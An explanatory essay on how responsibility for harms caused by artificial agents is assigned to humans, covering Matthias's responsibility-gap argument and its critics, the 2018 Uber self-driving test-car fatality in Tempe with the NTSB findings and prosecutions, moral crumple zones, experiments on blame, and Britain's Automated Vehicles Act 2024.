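# Assigning Responsibility to the Humans Who Run Artificial Agents

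## What it means to make a person responsible for an artificial agent

An artificial agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions without a human deciding each one. A self-driving car is an artificial agent, and so is a program that answers a shop's customers and sends them refunds. Such agents sometimes do harm, including through actions that nobody ordered or expected. Legislators, companies and philosophers have tried to settle in advance which human will answer for that harm. They usually do this through a designation, which is a formal act (such as a statute, contract, company policy or job description) that assigns a responsibility to a person or organisation.

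"Responsibility" covers several things, and a designation that assigns one of them may not assign the others. In a well-known philosophical argument published in 2004, Andreas Matthias also claimed that some machines act in ways for which nobody could justly be held responsible.

### Duties before the event and responsibility after it

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the meanings of "responsible" with a story about a ship's captain, which Karin Boxer examines in a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and the ship was lost. He said the winter storms were responsible. Doctors judged him sane enough to be responsible for his actions, a criminal court found him responsible for negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives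 and property. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four senses: having the duties of a role, causing an outcome (which a storm can do as well as a person), being legally or morally liable, and having the mental capacity to appreciate reasons and act on them.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a person's position. Hart defined "position" broadly. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. He suspected that the word "responsibility" fits broad tasks that need care over a long period, but fits badly with a single order, such as telling a soldier to present arms. Looking after an agent is nearly always a broad task, since no one can list beforehand everything the person will have to do. The captain already had this responsibility on the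 day he sailed, before he had done anything wrong, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it prospective. Responsibility is retrospective when people judge someone for what he or she has done.

After a harm, people may want to get an explanation from someone, blame someone, or make someone pay. A person is answerable if others can justifiably demand that she explain and justify what happened, whether or not she was at fault. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to give such an answer as the basic kind of responsibility. A rational person can offer a justification, that she had good enough reasons for what she did, or an excuse, that she did not but had good enough reasons for being so frightened or confused that she acted as she did. Gardner builds on J. R. Lucas's complaint that philosophers dwell too much on blame, when people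 who ask "why did you do it?" often just want to understand.

A person is blameworthy when they are a fitting target of blame because they were at fault. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on people who supervise AI agents, the person first owes an answer and faces blame only if that answer fails. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it without any fault (strict liability). Attribution, in law, means treating an agent's act as the act of a particular person or organisation before asking what legal consequences follow. For example, if a company's purchasing program places an order, the law may count it as the company's order, but that doesn't settle whether anyone owes damages.

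Duties, answerability, blame and liability can fall on different people. Suppose a hospital runs an agent that reorders medicines overnight, and a patient is harmed after it cancels the insulin order. The pharmacist who takes over watching the agent next Monday has duties, but nothing yet to answer for. The retired chief pharmacist who chose the agent no longer has duties there, but an inquiry can fairly ask her why she chose it. If her reasons were good, she is neither to blame nor liable. The hospital's insurer has to pay, although it had no duties towards the agent, has no conduct to explain and did nothing wrong. Blame on its own is harder to find, because we can ordinarily ask the person at fault for an explanation. One example would be a visitor who saw the cancellation on a screen, understood it, kept quiet out of indifference, and died before anyone could ask him why. He held no post,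 and English law, for one, puts no general duty on a bystander to speak up.

### Who can be named, and what blame requires

Several parties are involved closely enough with an agent to be designated as responsible for it. The developer builds the agent or its underlying model. The deployer, which in the example is the hospital, uses the agent for its own purposes. The operator runs the agent while it acts, and may be the hospital or a contractor. The overseer is the natural person whose job is to watch the agent and intervene. A user, such as a nurse who asks for stock, gives the agent tasks or works with its results. Philosophers and lawyers also speak of the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it is meant to follow.

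A private person who runs an agent on a laptop may be deployer, operator, overseer and user all at once. In larger systems, these roles are divided among many parties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, list the parties behind a single partly automated car: the driver, the carmaker, one company that supplies the digital systems and another that supplies the machine learning, other drivers whose trips provide data, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. The literature calls this "the problem of many hands", because each party contributes something but perhaps none contributes enough to deserve the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds the same problem in current software agents. What such an agent does depends on its standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model itself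 generates, and what tools and other agents return. Users, developers and deployers each lack complete control over this combination of inputs.

Lack of control matters because philosophers have traditionally held that a person is to blame for an action only if she had control over it and knew what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea from Hart back to Aristotle, as the capacities to understand the considerations that bear on one's action and to direct one's own behaviour. Most people would not blame a man who was pushed down the stairs into another person, because he had no control, or a cook who served nuts from a mislabelled jar, because she did not know the jar held nuts.

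A person can meet the knowledge condition without having actually known, because the law of negligence also holds people to what they should have known. Neither the knowledge condition nor the control condition applies fully to kinds of responsibility other than blame. The retired chief pharmacist can explain her choice even though she had no control over the agent on the night in question, and the insurer's duty to pay does not depend on its control or knowledge.

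### Matthias's argument

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do in normal use. For simple things, a common understanding takes the place of a manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents and that society absorbs the loss. His example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. He worries that a growing class of machines will make such accidents a regular event.

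The reason is that these machines learn. A programmer writes every statement of a conventional program and can go back and inspect it. What a neural network has learned is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the designer has to infer it by testing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, makes those tests less reliable because the system keeps learning in service and the results go out of date. Matthias gives the example of a lift system in a ninety-storey tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the system should keep idle lifts waiting there, then stop when the conference ends. It can only learn this by trying things, some of which will be wrong. If one of its lifts strands an executive for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer did not program the delay and could not have predicted it.

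Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives to choose from.
2. A person controls a machine, in this sense, only as far as she can predict what it will do.
3. A machine that learns in operation changes the rules it acts on, in response to surroundings that neither its maker nor its operator determines.
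4. So some actions of such a machine are ones that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
5. So there are harms for which it is unjust to hold the maker or the operator responsible, and traditional practice offers nobody else.

A responsibility gap occurs when an artificial agent causes a harm for which no human can justly be held responsible. Matthias writes that society "must decide between not using this kind of machine anymore", which he thinks is unrealistic, and "facing a responsibility gap, which cannot be bridged by traditional concepts of responsibility ascription".

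Matthias is unconvinced by the obvious suggestion to put a human in charge of checking the machine. He argues that a person cannot check a machine that has information she lacks or works too fast for her to follow. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. If a pathologist were available to confirm each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Anyone who designates an overseer has to deal with this objection.

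The argument is more than twenty years old, and its premise about learning in operation no longer describes every agent that people worry about. Many current software agents run on a language model whose weights stay fixed while it works. Their makers and operators still cannot predict each action, because of the mixture of instructions and inputs that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that opacity and complexity can produce gaps with or without learning. So a defender of Matthias can rewrite the third premise and keep the rest.

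A more serious weakness is the ambiguity of "responsible". Matthias says that calling a person responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper object of resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. He adds in a note that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. But control is a plausible requirement for blame and a much less plausible one for owing an explanation or a payment. Even if every premise is true, it follows only that nobody is to blame for certain acts of machines, and someone may still have to explain them or pay for the damage.

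### Johnson's reply: who answers is a choice

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, challenges the argument at a similar point. She reviews other critics who reject the control requirement outright. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini point out that people already have ways of assigning responsibility without control, most obviously strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that being an engineer is enough to make someone answerable for machines they cannot control.

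Johnson argues that Matthias conflates two decisions. People may decide to put an agent into service that nobody can fully understand or control. Accepting an arrangement in which no human answers for it is a separate decision, and nothing about the machine forces them to make it. She adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relationship in which someone owes a forum an explanation and justification of his conduct, the forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Such a relationship depends on shared expectations, some informal and others written down in job descriptions, professional codes and user manuals. On this view, designating a responsible person is one of the ordinary ways to prevent a responsibility gap, and any gap that does open exists because people chose other arrangements.

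When Johnson wrote, the troubling kind of agent was mostly still to come, and she worried in part that people would grow comfortable with a responsibility gap if they were told it was inevitable. Companies have since deployed many agents whose individual actions they cannot predict. Of the two decisions she described, the one still open is who answers for these agents.

Johnson's reply works well against the claim that nobody can be answerable or liable, since she takes accountability to be the kind of responsibility at issue. It is weaker against the narrower claim about blame. Suppose a city passed a bylaw making the caretaker of each building responsible for whatever its lifts do. The caretaker would then have to answer complaints, and perhaps to pay. But no bylaw could make it fair for a passenger to resent him personally for a delay he could neither foresee nor prevent. Johnson's main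 reason for keeping humans responsible is that it keeps pressure on developers to make their devices safe. That is a good reason for liability, but it doesn't show that anyone was at fault.

Others accept the gap or deny that it exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, and "deflationists", who think it is not a real problem. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is close to the deflationist position, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be bad. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and call the concept of a gap incoherent. In their view, it distracts from the real problem, a lack of control.

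Simpson and Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, probably offer the most developed deflationist position. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this as long as everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept failures by robots on similar terms, if the failures are as rare as the technology allows and no individual bears an undue share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers and courts broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but the question is still open for AI, and a threshold of technical feasibility would in effect let the engineers decide it. The objection seems right, and it suggests that, apart from helping to find a culprit, a designation can state what care a given person must take, so that a later failure to take it counts as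 a fault.

### Four gaps, and what a designation can do about each

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias found only one of four gaps.

He found the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and nobody is blameworthy because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The two authors' example is an avoidable road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They add that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machine learning existed. Naming a person responsible does not put her at fault, so it cannot close this gap directly. It can do so indirectly if it gives her, beforehand, the knowledge and power whose absence would have excused her. A military commander who has been properly trained, knows that a weapon system is unpredictable and sends it on a mission anyway can be culpable for that decision when the weapon unlawfully kills civilians.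 So can a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. Both are culpable for their own decisions. It is a separate proposal that a commander could also accept blame in advance for what the weapon then does. The two authors are more hesitant about developers, who often have little say in whether a product is released.

The moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis. Designating her as responsible achieves very little by itself, because a formal duty to explain does not make her better able to do it. The hospital would have to buy a system she can understand or train her on the one it has.

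Under public accountability, officials owe explanations to a public forum. Case workers who met claimants used to have discretion over matters such as welfare claims. With automated systems, much of that discretion has moved to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors. Virginia Eubanks has described contractors in the United States who could not or would not say why their benefit systems had failed. A statute can do much to address this gap by designating the official who must appear before the forum and requiring the contractor to give her its records, without which she would have nothing to report.

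The active responsibility gap exists when, before any harm occurs, those who design, run or use an agent do not see their duty to prevent harm, or see it but lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an IT manager who sincerely believes that the side effects of her product are none of her business. A written duty would quickly correct her. They also describe soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully, but who have had too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Another written duty would not help these soldiers much, because they need instruction and enough standing to refuse.

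Liability is deliberately left off the list. A scheme that pays victims regardless of fault may be a good thing, but a firm that can easily afford every fine has little reason to change its behaviour, and recklessness that happens to hurt nobody never reaches a court.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour a remedy that includes a condition they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one human involved in its design or use should understand well enough what the system can and cannot do, know that others may rightly hold her responsible for the action, and be capable of living up to that role. The condition is also a useful test for any decision to designate someone as responsible. Designating someone who lacks the knowledge or the capacity makes her a scapegoat, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count as a failure, as they do letting everyone off.

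### Errors that one can expect but not locate

Much of this depends on the premise that nobody can predict what the machine will do, but that premise is ambiguous. Suppose the shop's refund agent pays the wrong customer on average once in 10,000 actions, its errors are independent, and it will take 50,000 actions this year. The expected number of errors is 50,000 × 1/10,000 = 5. The chance of no errors is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7 per cent. So the operator can be more than 99 per cent sure that at least one refund will go to the wrong customer, and about 93 per cent sure that the total will be between two and nine.

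She knows almost nothing useful about any single refund. If she picked one and predicted an error, she would be wrong 9,999 times in 10,000. She could read every refund before it went out, but at a minute each, that would take 833 hours to catch about five mistakes. As with Matthias's pathologist, the shop would hardly need the agent if she did that much checking. Misdirected refunds are thus a foreseeable kind of harm, meaning one that can be expected to occur sometime even if nobody can predict any particular instance.

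Matthias grants in a note that one can predict a learning machine statistically, and gives the example of a finding that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their optimum. He answers that such a figure does not guarantee against errors and so does not help with responsibility. He is right about the individual refund. The operator could not have known that this one would go wrong, and it would be unfair to blame her as though she had chosen to pay the wrong person. But she did choose to let the agent take 50,000 actions, and she had both control and knowledge when she made that choice. She could have capped each refund at £50, which would limit the loss from five errors to £250. She could also have held payments for a day so that someone might notice a mistake, or decided against using the agent. Matthias comes close to conceding this in another note, where he allows that a manufacturer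 might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. It is the more important point for anyone drafting a designation, because a named person can get the decision to run the agent right or wrong.

A weaker version of his argument still holds. There may be nobody to blame for this particular error, but someone may still be to blame for a policy that made such errors nearly certain. The policy is not necessarily blameworthy, because foreseeing a harm does not make it wrong to run the risk. If the operator capped the refunds, reimbursed whoever lost out, and knew that human clerks make more mistakes than the agent does, she is still answerable for the policy, but she can justify it and nobody has grounds to blame her.

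In most of Matthias's own examples, the general kind of harm was foreseeable. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery, starts galloping, and injures a small child. Nobody foresaw the galloping, but it is easy to foresee that a robot running around a flat may collide with a child. In the cancer example, he himself says that the program's designers accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours, so they knew about this kind of error from the start.

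This applies only when the kind of harm is narrow enough to suggest a precaution. An operator who knows only that something will go wrong, which is true of every machine, has no specific precaution to take. The figure of one in 10,000 also needs evidence, usually from the developer's tests or a record of earlier use, and it holds only while conditions stay similar. If an agent does harm of a type that nobody had seen or had reason to look for, the statistics don't cover it and Matthias's argument applies in full. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021), a doctoral thesis, examines who, if anyone, is morally responsible when a harm was unforeseen.

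The operator who never asked about the error rate falls between the one who knew it and the one who could not have known it. She did not foresee the misdirected refunds, but she could have learned of the risk by asking the developer. The law of negligence covers cases like hers, but philosophers disagree about whether such ignorance is enough for blame. Greenberg, in *What does it say about me*, argues that neither Hart nor Joseph Raz explains why negligence reflects badly enough on a person to justify blame, and proposes considering the quality of the person's will as well as their capacities. A designation can make the operator's case easier to judge. If her job description required her to obtain the error rate before switching the agent on, her ignorance is itself a breach of a duty she knew she had.

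## The safety operator in Uber's test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Uber had put an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driving seat and instructed her in writing to prevent collisions. The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

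### What the job required

Once she had switched the system on, an operator had to monitor it and the road, and keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. She had to take control in an emergency to avoid a collision, and report unusual events through a tablet on the dashboard.

As the operator, Vasquez could override the system at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, taught them the system's limitations, and had them practise on a closed course with motorised dummies that stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. Vasquez had since completed this test route 73 times with the system driving.

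She also knew the rule on phones. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber banned drivers from using hand-held devices in test vehicles and allowed only mounted, hands-free devices for official tasks. Trainers went over the policy with her in June 2017. Uber had no record that she signed it, but she signed a general promise to follow the programme's rules, and posters beside the drivers' lounge repeated the ban.

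Arizona required little of companies testing self-driving cars beyond a person who could take over. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies that tested cars with nobody inside to declare in writing, among other things, that the car could bring itself to a reasonably safe condition if the system failed. A company with a person aboard did not have to make this declaration, and Uber did not make it. In effect, Arizona accepted the operator in place of a written assurance about the car.

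### The last six seconds

The NTSB used the car's data and footage from a camera facing the driver's seat to reconstruct what the software and the operator were doing. The car detected Herzberg with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
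| 5.6 | Radar detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object and the system assumes it is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classifies her as a vehicle, then switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
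| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; it is too late to steer around her, and the system suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left, at 39 mph |

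The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also given it no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

A collision with someone crossing mid-block was a foreseeable kind of harm in the sense already described, even though nobody could have predicted that sequence of labels. Uber had foreseen it, since it trained its operators for exactly that situation.

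Three decisions about braking left the operator as the main protection. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the system withhold braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or changing deceleration too abruptly. The operator got no alert when that second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the system would brake up to its limit only to prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. Finally, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands.

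Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, in Britain, ran a physical test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably.

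An attentive human could probably have prevented the death too. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from Herzberg's path, on a lit road with nothing blocking the view. The NTSB calculated that maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time.

### What Uber had decided about the role

When Vasquez started her training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other noted events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. Uber said that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it put more test vehicles on the road. The NTSB concluded that the sole operator now had more to do, since she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and that the car no longer had a second person who could watch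 the road.

Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber was supposed to dismiss operators who physically used a phone while operating a test vehicle, but it dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

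Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also held those duties, without any experience in safety management. Uber had thus made one person at the top of the division and another in the driver's seat responsible for safety, and gave neither enough of what they needed to do the job well.

Uber restarted road tests in December 2018 with two people in each car, a limit of four hours per shift in the driving seat, and cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and stopped suppressing its own emergency braking. Uber took nine months to make these changes, and Vasquez had no authority to make any of them.

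### Why people watch a reliable machine badly

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than the job requires. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. It gets worse as systems become more reliable, because people are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails. When a car's dangerous mistakes are months apart, an operator can look at the road thousands of times and find nothing to do. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

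Investigators measured Vasquez's attention by timing her glances on the video. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent nearly eleven of them (34 per cent) looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds. These figures describe one person on one night, so they don't show how often operators in general stopped watching. But Uber caught 18 operators with so few checks, which suggests that she was not unusual.

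She did react when the machine prompted her. Some 19 minutes before the crash the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With Herzberg, it gave her no sound until 0.2 seconds before impact. An operator who responds well to alarms may still be a poor safeguard against a failure that the machine does not detect, and this is the kind of failure for which a human monitor is most needed. (Reviewers who defer to a system's recommendations fail in a different way, since they do look at what the machine has produced.)

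Complacency only partly explains Vasquez's distraction, which the NTSB described both as a typical effect of complacency and as deliberate. Her account began streaming a television show at 9.16 p.m. Judging by the length of the trip, the car reached a public road at about 9.19, so the show was playing before there was any traffic to watch. Seventy-three uneventful runs may have made this seem safe to her, but starting a show, unlike losing focus, is a choice.

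### Three verdicts

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

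The Board names a "probable cause" mainly to help others prevent the next crash. It does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the events were "predictable except for the exact time and place". He also applied the word "complacency" to Uber's managers, because they had removed the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

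Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, took over the decision on whether to charge Uber because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with the company. In her letter, which the law firm Jones Day (2019) quotes, she found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no further explanation. It is therefore unclear whether she thought that Uber had behaved acceptably, that the legal standard was too hard to meet, or that the operator's conduct was decisive. She wrote the letter eight months before the Board adopted its report. Uber did, however, settle with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported.

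Polk sent the case back to Maricopa County for a decision on further charges, according to TribLive's *Arizona prosecutor says Uber not criminally liable in crash*. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) adds that the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

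At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. This is wrong about her role, because Uber had also given her the note-taker's job, but it is closer to the truth about the moment of the crash, since she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. Her lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a death was not a matter of "if but when".

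Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone in the console. She had told its investigators that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. She was not watching the road in either the defence's account or the NTSB's, but if the defence was right, the company's messages were distracting her from following its safety rule, which would strengthen the case against Uber.

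### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used this crash to introduce an influential criticism of relying on a human backup. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, even though she had only limited control over the system. Blaming her protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it. Press coverage and the structure of the system can create a moral crumple zone by accident.

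One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that they were acting on wrong information, in a control room that other people had designed, at a plant whose managers had ignored recurring problems.

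Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to do their job and misread the plant, Vasquez had a clear view of the road, knew that she wasn't looking at it, and could have stopped the car. She met the traditional conditions for blame, which are control and knowledge, at least for her decision to look away. Her duty was clear, she had been trained for it, and she neglected it for about a third of the drive. It would be a mistake to use Elish's concept to excuse her.

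But Elish's claim is also about control over the whole system, and Vasquez had very little of that. Suppose a more careful operator had seen a stopped school bus, one of the events Uber wanted reported, and had glanced at the tablet for two seconds just as the car left the curve. She would have been doing her job, but she would have missed the 1.9 seconds she had to brake. Uber had set up the test so that an ordinary glance at the wrong moment could kill someone, and it had removed the braking systems that might have compensated. That risk existed whoever the operator was, though Vasquez made it much worse.

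Vasquez's neglect and Uber's decisions call for separate judgements, and blaming her doesn't reduce the blame that Uber's managers may deserve. The criminal proceedings dealt in detail only with her neglect. But Uber settled with the family, had to account for its conduct to federal investigators, and lost its permission to test in Arizona. The idea of the moral crumple zone therefore fits the criminal outcome fairly well and the rest of the aftermath less well. Even the fit with the criminal outcome is uncertain, because Polk did not explain why the company was cleared, and Vasquez's presence may have had nothing to do with it.

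### Experiments on blame

If Elish is right about how people assign responsibility, the pattern should appear when strangers judge invented cases. Awad, Levine and colleagues tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using short stories about a car killing a pedestrian. In their first study, each car had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who monitored and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. The 786 participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on scales up to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

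In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver mistakenly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the secondary driver about 64 points higher than the primary driver, and it made no reliable difference whether the secondary driver was a human or a machine.

The result changed when both drivers erred, with the primary driver heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failing to step in. Participants then rated humans about 17 points higher than machines. The Tempe crash resembles this case, with a machine as the primary driver and a human as the secondary. A primary machine driver scored 57.2 when its backup was a human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it did the same thing in both stories. In a second study, with 382 participants, a fully automated car scored 75.6, against 59.5 for a machine with a human backup.

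Awad and colleagues interpret this as a drop in blame for the machine when a human is involved. Part of the drop may be reasonable, since the manufacturer is responsible for both mistakes in a car with two machine drivers. But this doesn't explain the other comparison, in which the human and the machine shared one car, both erred, and participants still rated the human higher. The size of this gap is uncertain. It ranged from 2.6 to 10.7 points in three further studies and was smallest in the largest of them, which had 2,000 participants.

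Later experiments point in the same direction. *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, which Avery wrote while Vasquez was awaiting trial, studied "handoffs", in which a machine passes a decision to a human. One set of experiments concerned a crash of a partly automated car, and the other a racially biased bail decision that a judge made with an algorithm's help. In both, people eligible for jury service placed most of the fault on the human who received the handoff, ahead of the machine, its developers and the company responsible for it, even when that human probably could not have met any reasonable standard of care. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally. Participant groups assigned more fault to actors they saw as more capable of moral conduct, which suggests that people look for someone they can properly blame and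 find only the human.

Avery calls this "fumble bias" and presents the Uber crash as an example, but it fits only partly. A handoff 0.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for anyone to use. However, Vasquez had a duty to watch throughout the trip, and she had failed in it well before the alert. Her case was also never decided by a jury. The experiments tested ordinary people, so they cannot show that bias shaped the prosecutors' choice of whom to charge. They do suggest that Uber would have had an advantage before a jury if it and Vasquez had both stood trial.

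The two articles propose different remedies. In Avery's final study, teaching people about handoffs seemed to partly correct the bias, so judges might give jurors similar instructions. Awad and colleagues would rather have national legislation than juries set the safety standards for such cars. Britain has passed a law giving the person in the driving seat immunity for how certain self-driving cars drive.

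## Britain's legal roles for self-driving vehicles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* applies only to vehicles that can drive safely and legally without anyone watching in case they need to step in. Uber's test car relied on its operator to watch the road, so under the Act she would have remained an ordinary driver. For vehicles that meet the standard, Parliament created three roles: a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, an operator that oversees journeys with nobody in the driving seat, and a person in the driving seat who may have to take over.

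The scheme largely follows *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend changes to the law in Britain. The Commissions cited research on the difficulty of passive monitoring and concluded that once someone is no longer watching or thinking about the road, it is unfair to hold her accountable for what she fails to notice. A car that needs a human monitor should therefore leave her with all the duties of a driver, and a car that counts as self-driving should not depend on her attention.

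The Law Commissions did think she could respond to a clear signal. People notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it, and the Commissions saw no reason why a car could not alert a person in the same way.

### The company that answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", named in a public register. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Law Commissions expected it to be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership between them, and wanted it to have been closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety. The entity's general responsibility is to ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test in the places and circumstances for which the Secretary of State for Transport authorised it.

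The vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a human in control, such as running a red light. The Secretary of State can then fine the company, order it to prevent a repeat or to compensate other road users, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. None of this requires proof that anyone at the company was at fault. The test requires only an "acceptably low risk" of infractions, so ministers will authorise vehicles knowing that some infractions will occur. The Act makes the company responsible in advance for these foreseeable kinds of harm.

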